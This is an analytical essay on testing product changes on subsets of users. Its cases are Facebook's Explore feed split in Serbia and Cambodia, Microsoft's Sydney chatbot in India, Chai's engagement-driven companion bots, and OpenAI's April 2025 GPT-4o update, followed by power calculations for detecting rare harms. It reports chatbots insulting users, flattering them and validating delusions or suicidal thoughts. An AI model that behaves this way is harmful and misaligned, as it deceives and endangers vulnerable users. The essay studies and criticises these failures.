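Stevan Dojčinović edited a nonprofit investigative news organization in Serbia that depended on Facebook for more than half of its monthly page views. When its stories stopped appearing as usual, he assumed it was a glitch. In *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg* (2017), an opinion article for *The New York Times*, he called Serbia "an unwilling laboratory" and said the change threatened his organization's existence and citizens' ability to learn the truth about their leaders. He wrote that people in Serbia could hold Facebook accountable only by criticizing it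 in public, and wondered whether this was why the company had chosen small countries far from most Americans' concerns.

That last point was a guess about motive, and no published evidence settles it. His complaint about accountability holds whatever the motive was, because he had to appeal to American readers to put pressure on a company that had changed how his country got its news.

Mosseri soon conceded that Facebook had communicated badly. Five days after the test began, he said the company was very unlikely to extend it to other countries in its existing form (Poynter, 2017). But he opposed telling publishers about every test, because most tested features never launch and he did not want to frighten people for nothing. The test ran for another four months. Since Facebook did not expect to impose the split on everyone, any harm from the test was additional, as in the emotional contagion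 experiment.

In *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) announced in March that users did not want two feeds. They said in surveys that they were less satisfied with what they saw, and the split had not helped them connect more with friends and family. He also acknowledged feedback that the test had made important information harder to reach. He wrote that Facebook would change how it evaluated where to test new products but, as The Express Tribune observed, he did not say how.

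### Sydney in India

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Users soon found that the chatbot could become hostile in long conversations. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, published an exchange in which it told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

Readers then discovered an older complaint, described in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023). On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had gone to Microsoft's support forum to post replies from a company chatbot called Sydney. According to the post, Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting its behavior, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

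According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), a customer service representative replied on the forum that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user said that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In another exchange, dated December 5 and reported by Futurism, the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused a user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk owned the company.

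Microsoft confirmed the earlier tests after the worldwide preview drew attention to them. In MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023), spokesperson Caitlin Roulston explains that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company began testing in India in late 2020. She said lessons from those tests informed the new Bing. According to Matsakis, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had been in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed some.

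By then the preview had testers in more than 169 countries, according to Bloomberg. Microsoft attributed some of the strange replies to very long chats and capped the length of conversations. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such problems would be impossible to discover in the lab. He may have been right about the lab, but a user in a public test had apparently reported such a problem more than two months before the launch.

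### What Microsoft knew

Neither Mollman nor Futurism could verify the forum transcripts, and Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange. The transcripts are still credible because they closely resemble what Roose and others saw later, and Gupta posted before there was a public Bing chatbot to imitate. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) links to an archived copy.

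The evidence that Microsoft also tested Sydney in Indonesia is weaker. Mollman traces the claim to Ben Schmidt, an executive at a data-mapping company, who wrote on social media only that this seemed to have happened. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* repeated the claim and concluded that the company knew of the flaws and launched anyway. The forum shows that someone at Microsoft received a complaint, but not that anyone who could have delayed the launch read it, and Parakhin said he had not known of such problems. Even if he hadn't, the users in India were no better off, and a test group can protect later users only if the company reads the group's reports.

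It is also unclear which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft described Sydney as older than the Bing preview, and similar behavior in two models need not have the same cause. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, an investigation by *The New Yorker* found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing, on Bing users in India before its release. The two companies had a joint board to review models before release, whose processes Microsoft dates to 2021, but the test reportedly went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. A Microsoft spokesperson initially denied that the India tests used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did. Some people in India may therefore have used a model much closer to the final product than the phrase "earlier models" suggests, though no public evidence links GPT-4 to Gupta's conversation.

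### The case for starting in one country

Technology companies have long favored small, distant, English-speaking markets for testing changes. Quartz's *Want to get the next Facebook update before anyone else?* explains the appeal of New Zealand, where Facebook first introduced its Timeline profiles. A small population makes a test cheap, isolation keeps glitches away from larger markets, and American companies do not have to translate users' complaints. Such a test is also easy to end, because the company can restore the old version for the whole country and give everyone there the same message.

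Choosing test users by country also lets the people affected work out together what has happened, an advantage companies probably do not seek. Struhárik published an account of the losses in Slovakia two days after Explore began, and editors elsewhere could compare their figures with his. If Facebook had scattered the same number of test users around the world, most publishers would have seen a small dip and attributed it to the time of day.

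The statistical case is weaker than the number of users suggests, because people in one country share its politics, holidays and news. When a test assigns whole groups, the standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' behavior. Cambodia had almost 5 million Facebook users. If *ρ* were only 0.001, they would provide about as much information on the effect of a change as 1,000 independently chosen people. The estimate would improve with more countries but hardly at all with more Cambodians.

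Companies can also capture network effects with areas smaller than a country. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes tests that assign versions by city or delivery zone, or by clusters of people who mostly interact with each other. Both methods limit the influence of one group on another but reduce statistical power. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that Facebook later tested a change to its job listings using areas within which people commute to work. Because people look for jobs near home, the team could measure the effect on employers directly for the first time. Commuting areas would have worked less well for Explore, since a national newspaper has readers in all of them, but they would have left part of each country with its usual news.

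Network effects hardly apply to most chatbots. One person's private conversation with Sydney did not change the answers anyone else received, so testing on a random sample of users would have worked at least as well as testing in one country. Microsoft might have had other reasons to start in India, but it has not published any. Testing in one country is a better choice when the change is local, such as support for a new language.

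### The case against

Concentrating a change can make its harm worse as well as more visible. If 1% of a newspaper's followers stop seeing its posts, it loses 1% of its reach, but if all of them do, it may have to lay off staff or close. If it closes, even readers who never used Facebook lose it. Similarly, withholding information from most of a country's voters during an election can do damage that withholding it from the same number of people around the world would not.

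Small countries also have little power over the company. Losing Cambodia would have done Facebook little harm, and its government, accused of silencing independent media, had no obvious reason to defend them. Khmerload's chief executive, In Vichet, proposed testing on part of a country's population and said that using only less developed countries looked like discrimination.

Strong institutions and a shared language don't fully protect users from these tests. Gupta complained in English, on Microsoft's own forum, and still got nowhere. Someone writing in Khmer or Sinhala would have faced the same indifference and a language barrier. Australia has capable regulators and shares a language with Silicon Valley, but New America's *Australia* (2018) describes how the dating app Tinder tested a group-dating feature there that revealed which of a person's Facebook friends used the app. Tinder fixed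 the privacy problem before releasing the feature more widely, but by then the Australian users' friends had already seen their profiles.

### Clinical trials in poorer countries

Medical researchers have faced a more serious version of this problem. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine (AZT) cut the share of HIV-positive mothers who passed the virus to their babies from about 25% to 8%. The treatment was too expensive and complicated for most poor countries, so researchers tested shorter courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Many of these trials gave some women a placebo, although an effective treatment existed.

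Writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe argued that the researchers could not have done this in the United States and should have compared the short course with the proven long course. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two main US health research agencies involved, replied that women in these countries had no access to the long course. They argued that researchers needed to know whether an affordable treatment worked better than nothing, and that a placebo trial would show this fastest. In Thailand, the short course halved transmission.

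The defense holds only if the trial answers a question that matters to the host country and people there get the treatment if it works. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires research with vulnerable groups to respond to their needs and have a prospect of benefiting them. It also generally allows such research only when a less vulnerable group could not take part instead.

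Explore does badly by this standard. Mosseri attributed the demand for a friends-only feed to Facebook's users in general, and the company never said why it chose Cambodians or Serbs to try it. Sydney does somewhat better, since a chatbot that worked would have been useful in India too. But investigators in a drug trial have to ask participants about bad reactions and report serious ones, while Gupta had to find a public forum and explain the problem to someone who did not recognize it. The risks in a feed or a chatbot are usually far smaller than in an HIV trial, which may justify lighter rules on consent. The smaller risks do not excuse a company for failing to collect complaints, since collecting them is easy and is the purpose of the test.

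### Going last

Europeans often get new AI products late. Google released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's data protection authority said it lacked information about the product. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the company said it needed further outside reviews. EU rules on assessing risks before launch can add to the delays.

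People who wait for a product go without its benefits, which may be a real loss if it helps them understand a medical result. They gain from waiting only if the first users uncover a fault, the company fixes it, and the fault would have affected later users too. Tinder's privacy flaw met all three conditions. But American users cannot reveal how a chatbot misreads a question in Slovak or gets Polish law wrong. Those faults will still be there when the product reaches Europe, and by then the company may think testing is over.

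On June 4, 2026, OpenAI released an upgraded ChatGPT memory, first to paying subscribers in the United States. This was a change in model behavior, since what a chatbot remembers about people affects how it answers them. OpenAI started in its home market, where its staff read the language and users can complain to journalists and officials whom the company cannot easily ignore. These users were better placed than Gupta to get a fault fixed, and they received the early benefit of the upgrade along with the early risk.

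## Small test groups judged by engagement: Chai and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that draws its test group at random from all its users avoids putting the whole risk on one country, but it still has to decide what would count as a bad result. Many makers of consumer apps judge a new version by engagement, meaning how long people use it, whether they like it and whether they come back. Chai Research, a California company with an app for talking to AI companions, has published several such A/B tests. OpenAI relied on similar measures in April 2025 when it approved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much.

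### How Chai selected more engaging replies

On Chai, people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made those characters more engaging. The company started with a version of GPT-J, an open language model, that had been further trained on novels and other literature. It then built a reward model to predict which replies would hold a user's attention.

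A reward model learns from examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to label examples is slow, so Irvine and colleagues took the labels from users' behavior. Under one rule, they labeled a reply bad if the conversation ended just after it and good if the user kept talking. Under another, they labeled a reply bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. Chai had 50 million partial conversations to learn from.

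For each user message, GPT-J wrote several candidate replies, usually four. The reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. GPT-J's weights stayed the same, so the change in behavior came from the system around the model.

Chai judged the result mainly by mean conversation length, which is the average number of messages a user sends in a session, and day-30 retention, which is the share of users who talk to the chatbot on the 30th day after their first conversation. It measured conversation length in groups drawn at random from new and existing users, usually over 12 hours. For retention, it divided new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. The table shows a 30-day test of three reward models, each compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

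| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A 30.3% rise in retention means that for every 100 people who would otherwise have come back on day 30, about 130 did. Irvine and colleagues published only relative changes, so readers can't tell what share of newcomers stayed.

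The paper's summary reports that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and that this raised retention by more than 30%, but the two figures come from different versions of the chatbot. The version with the best retention lengthened conversations by 16.8%, and the version that lengthened them most improved retention least. Chai would have picked a different version depending on which measure it used, though both were meant to reflect how much people enjoyed the app. A reward model aimed at four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error.

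### What the tests did not measure

None of these numbers measures whether the app was good for its users. Chai did not report whether they slept less, saw fewer friends or felt worse after a month.

It also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average length, because a few enormous ones would have made the average unstable. That was statistically sensible, but it hid the heaviest use. On October 25, 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% of them, more than 6,000, had over 500. Very long conversations are an obvious place to look for dependence. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a later study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and MIT, in which extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes. The heavy use may not have caused those outcomes.

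Chai studied safety mostly in the sense of avoiding offensive language. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned new users to five models and compared user retention after 30 days. The safety score in the table is the average probability that a reply was safe, as estimated by software that detects toxic language.

| Model | Safety score | Retention compared with the first model |
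|---|---|---|
| GPT-J trained on literature | 50.5% | (baseline) |
| The same, with more training on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' suggested replies, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' suggested replies ("unsafe") | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The "unsafe" model with a moderation filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that a company can moderate without losing users, since the filter raised both safety and retention. The comparison supports this, but the unfiltered "unsafe" model also retained more users than the safest one. A company choosing between those two by retention would have released the one that used more toxic language.

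The score also misses much of what can go wrong with a companion. Lu and colleagues selected safe training material with a tool that they said looked for hate, sexual content and violence. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) tracked safety across the app by the share of words that appeared on a list of terms for hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. A warm reply that agrees with someone's delusion, or suggests that nobody else understands them, may contain none of the listed words.

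None of these papers mentions asking users for consent, telling them about the tests or submitting the plans to an ethics review board. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on a test that again gave groups of new users different models for 30 days, doesn't mention any of these steps either. Some of the researchers listed a University of Cambridge affiliation, so an ethics review could have taken place without appearing in the papers. Irvine and colleagues also published anonymized versions of the conversations they had used. Removing names from intimate conversations gives limited protection, because what people describe can identify them.

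### Newcomers as test subjects

New users have no earlier version to miss. Their reactions are also easier to interpret, because existing users have habits from the old version and may react to the change itself rather than to the new version's quality. But new users are less likely to report problems, because someone whose companion is manipulative from the start may assume that this is how the product works.

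Some people also try a companion app because they are struggling. In the Latent Space interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said that his first bots, which offered news or recipes, found no audience. His sister then built a therapist bot, which about 20 people used for an average of 20 minutes. He also said that people with depression and eating disorders had told the company that the AI helped them. They may be right, but their accounts mean that Chai could expect vulnerable people in any large group of new users.

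A company that tests on newcomers should therefore watch them for harm as well as enthusiasm. As with the Facebook experiment, it also matters whether the company expected one version to be worse. Chai had reason to expect this of its "unsafe" model because it had trained the model on material that included unsafe language. It gave the model to people who did not know there was a safer version.

Chai later decided that 30 days was too long to wait. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company now has 5,000 users rate each new model, which takes about three hours. It evaluates 20 to 50 models a day, or 100,000 to 250,000 trials. The app had 1.4 million daily users at the time, so if nobody tried more than one model, 7% to 18% of them were in a test on any given day. A three-hour test cannot detect effects that take weeks to develop, such as dependence or a worsening delusion.

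### A death in Belgium and Chai's safeguards

In March 2023, news outlets reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a Chai character. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) relays his widow's statement that he would still be alive without those conversations, which is her judgment rather than a court's finding. The character ran on GPT-J, the model Chai was using in its experiments, but no public evidence shows that he was in a test group.

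Beauchamp responded by showing reporters a feature that answered a question about suicide with a crisis hotline. The reporters could still get dangerous answers when they asked for them directly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. More than two years later, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked Chai about its practices between July and September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai has since said that it redirects messages about certain harms as they arrive.

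### How OpenAI approved the update

OpenAI described more checks than Chai did. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of a ChatGPT model went through automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees also talked to it at length, which the company called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the version to a small number of users in an A/B test. It did not say how many. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the product.

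No test in this process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people even when this goes against the facts or their interests. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The April update combined several adjustments that had looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

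*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

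The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, that some were more worried about tone and style, and that some felt the behavior was slightly off.

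Before OpenAI released HH, it received a warning that was vague by its own account but, according to the employees, specifically identified the fault that later embarrassed it. Either way, the people with the most experience of the chatbot's tone had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to test users' favorable response. It later called this the wrong decision.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Releasing the update to so many people in about a day left little time to pause partway. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it told users little about it. However, chief executive Sam Altman did announce on social media that GPT-4o had improved in intelligence and personality.

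Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

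Test users had liked HH, the version that the public later mocked, perhaps because praise is more convincing when it seems personal. Someone in a small test group who is told that an idea is brilliant can't know that thousands of others are hearing the same. After the release, people posted their conversations and could see the pattern. Alternatively, most users may have continued to like HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. In either case, the A/B test measured a real preference but did not detect the fault.

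The rollback returned people to another flawed version, the late-March update called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

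An A/B test cannot easily reveal this kind of drift, because it compares a new version only with the current one. If each update makes the model slightly more flattering, every comparison shows only a small difference, and the test no longer includes the older version that would make the change obvious. Keeping one old version as a permanent reference would help, but some users would have to go without improvements for a long time.

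### Why people can prefer a version that harms them

A company that releases only the versions people return to selects for whatever makes them return. Usefulness brings people back, but so can flattery, ending every answer with another suggestion, or avoiding admissions of ignorance that might send users to a competitor. Retention figures do not separate these causes. It is also easier to make a model more agreeable than more useful, so the versions in a test may differ more in agreeableness than in usefulness.

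Suppose a company chooses the candidate model with the highest retention, and each candidate's effect on retention is *U* + *F*, where *U* comes from usefulness and *F* from flattery. If *U* and *F* vary independently across candidates and are normally distributed with mean zero, flattery accounts on average for a share σ<sub>F</sub>²/(σ<sub>U</sub>² + σ<sub>F</sub>²) of the winner's advantage, where σ<sub>U</sub> and σ<sub>F</sub> are the standard deviations of *U* and *F*. If σ<sub>F</sub> is twice σ<sub>U</sub>, that share is four fifths. The company sees only the total effect, so it may reasonably believe that it has found a better assistant.

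How much such selection can change a chatbot depends on how often it happens. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and chose each time from a limited number of candidates, so A/B tests alone probably shaped its behavior only modestly. Chai tries more than a hundred models a week and so selects much more intensively. Beauchamp noticed early on that "if the AI gave a person a compliment, they would love it".

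The A/B test of the April update was also a weak check because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to flatter people for approval should do well on such a test. The tone team's judgment was valuable because it did not depend on those ratings.

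A version that pleases almost everyone can still be dangerous for a few users, and an average rating can hide this. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such users, too few to affect an average rating. Their use could even improve the results, because someone who is losing touch with reality and talks to a chatbot for hours every day counts as highly engaged. If that person takes the chatbot's advice to call a friend and closes the app, the test records a shorter session.

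OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is a reasonable defense, since people do abandon chatbots that give bad answers, and Chai's moderation filter improved retention as well as safety. A fall in retention is therefore a good reason to investigate a new version, but a rise is a poor reason to approve one unless the company also checks something that flattery would make worse, such as how often the model corrects a user's false belief.

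### What real use revealed

OpenAI argued after the rollback that its evaluations would never catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. This argument has some merit. The company said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and a test designed around older uses could easily have missed the consequences.

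The April update does not support that argument well, though, because employees had noticed the tone before the release. The small A/B test was also real use, and it missed the fault because OpenAI was not measuring it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators at the time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Those risks were not new to the company. In 2020, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger had tested how an earlier OpenAI model answered people with suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

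### Promises and later changes

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its staff's impressions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to judge feedback by long-term satisfaction and, in some cases, to add an opt-in test phase.

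OpenAI later released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and alerting parents in some cases, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. By 2026 it was listing small adjustments of tone in its release notes and testing new models on replayed conversations before release.

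These steps make a repeat less likely, but we can't tell from them whether OpenAI has ever held back a version that won its A/B test, which was its most important promise. The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was already letting people choose a friendlier personality, partly because some had found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

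### Reported harms and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and it persuaded a corporate recruiter that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet. Journalists can document what a chatbot wrote and what happened to the person, but without a comparison group they cannot tell how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

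HH is also unlikely to account for most of them, because it was available for only about four days. In the best-known case, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. After the filing, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, which is not an admission that it caused his death.

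Other families and users have sued. They allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered California courts to handle the cases together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The order did not decide whether the allegations were true.

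*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Four more people or families sued in San Francisco the same day, and Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that it rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and they cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement.

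OpenAI has said publicly that the April update became sycophantic unintentionally. The employees' accounts support that for the training, but the employees also say that OpenAI decided to release HH after colleagues had raised the problem. The coordinated California cases will involve shared discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Internal messages from April 2025 could show how explicit the tone team's warning was.

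## How many users a test must expose to reveal a rare harm

A small test group limits how many people a bad change can hurt. But if the harm is rare, the group may include nobody who suffers it, and the company may then release the change to everyone. A larger group helps only if the company measures the harm, and OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its A/B test of GPT-4o.

### The chance of seeing one case

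Suppose a change harms a share *p* of users, independently of one another. Each user escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* users in a test escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a test of 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 users and 95% with 30,000. In a product with 800 million users, the same harm would affect 80,000 people.

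The formula also gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, when a test finds no cases. At that rate, a test would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Chai gives each new model to 5,000 users, so even if a test found no cases of a harm, the harm could still affect as many as about one user in 1,700.

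If the test covers a share *q* of all users and no cases appear, the harm could still affect up to 3/*q* people after full release. For a 1% test, that is up to about 300 people, whether the product has a million users or a billion.

Drug researchers use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age or gender groups. If a test of 10,000 users includes 100 people over 80 and none of them is harmed, the rate of harm in that age group could still be as high as 3%.

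The calculation assumes the company would notice every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients and for how long. If a company notices only one case in ten, finding no cases among 10,000 users is no more reassuring than finding none among 1,000 users with perfect monitoring.

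### When the harm already occurs without the change

The rule of three suits a harm that never happens under the old version, but people experience psychosis and mania whether or not a company changes its chatbot, so a test has to show that the rate has risen. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of either condition. These signs come from conversations and are not diagnoses, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused them. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites the estimate alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported.

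Suppose, for illustration, that a new personality raised the weekly rate by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. In a group of 10,000, the company would expect 8.4 cases instead of 7. Chance alone makes such counts vary by about 3, so nobody could tell the difference. In roughly three out of ten tests of this size, the group with the harmful personality would have fewer cases than a control group of the same size.

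The number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The part in square brackets measures how much chance affects the two groups. The two *z* values set the test's error rates. By convention, they are 1.96, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power). The square of their sum is about 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.00154 / 0.00014², or about 616,000 users in each group.

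Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) give a common shortcut in *Power Analysis is Essential*, *n* ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation and δ the smallest effect worth detecting. Here it gives about 571,000 users per group, an underestimate because it ignores the slightly greater variation at the higher rate. They calculate that detecting a 2% relative change in an ordinary click rate of 7.19% takes about 516,000 users per group, which is fewer than detecting a 20% rise in the rare harm.

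The table applies the full formula to a one-week test and three possible rises.

| Rise in the weekly rate | Users needed in each group | Extra cases during the test | Extra cases in any week after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,350,000 | 165 | 56,000 |
| 20% | 616,000 | 86 | 112,000 |
| 100% | 34,000 | 24 | 560,000 |

At this scale, the case for a large test is strong. For a 20% rise, a test that adds 86 cases can prevent 112,000 a week. But smaller rises take more cases to detect, and a company does not know in advance how large a rise to expect. A test with 80% power would also miss one harmful version in five.

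A company can expose fewer people by making the control group much larger than the test group. People in the control group keep the old version, so they face no new risk, and counting more of them gives a more precise estimate of the old rate. With a very large control group, a test group of about 336,000 would be enough to detect the 20% rise, with about 47 extra cases instead of 86. LinkedIn's preference for an even split makes sense when users are scarce and the company wants a quick answer, but an uneven split is better when users are plentiful and the concern is harm.

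Smaller companies don't have this choice. An app with 1.4 million users, about as many as Chai had each day, would need to include 1.23 million of them in an evenly split test. Releasing the change to everyone would add about 196 cases a week, and the test would add 86 before it produced a result. A company this size cannot rely on a user test to find a modest rise in a rare harm, so it has to look for the harm in other ways.

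### Testing replies instead of counting crises

Automated detection also produces false positives, which make a real rise harder to see. OpenAI says it has to accept some of them for its system to find a useful share of dangerous conversations, just as an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector flagged one healthy user for every real case under the old version, and the same number of healthy users under the new one, the test for a 20% rise would need nearly 1.2 million users in each group.

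Partly because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also tests models before release on conversations it selects for their difficulty. In one such test of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. A few dozen conversations would be enough to reveal a gap that large, and no user has to be in danger to supply them.

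The method is efficient because every conversation in the test is a hard case, whereas almost everyone in a random sample is fine. But it measures only what the model writes, so the company still has to judge how a reply would affect a person. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The error rates also don't apply to ordinary traffic, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong.

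The company's newer method, which replays conversations with a new model, partly fills this gap by estimating how often a fault will occur in normal use, but neither method can show the effects of months of use.

### Growing the test group in stages

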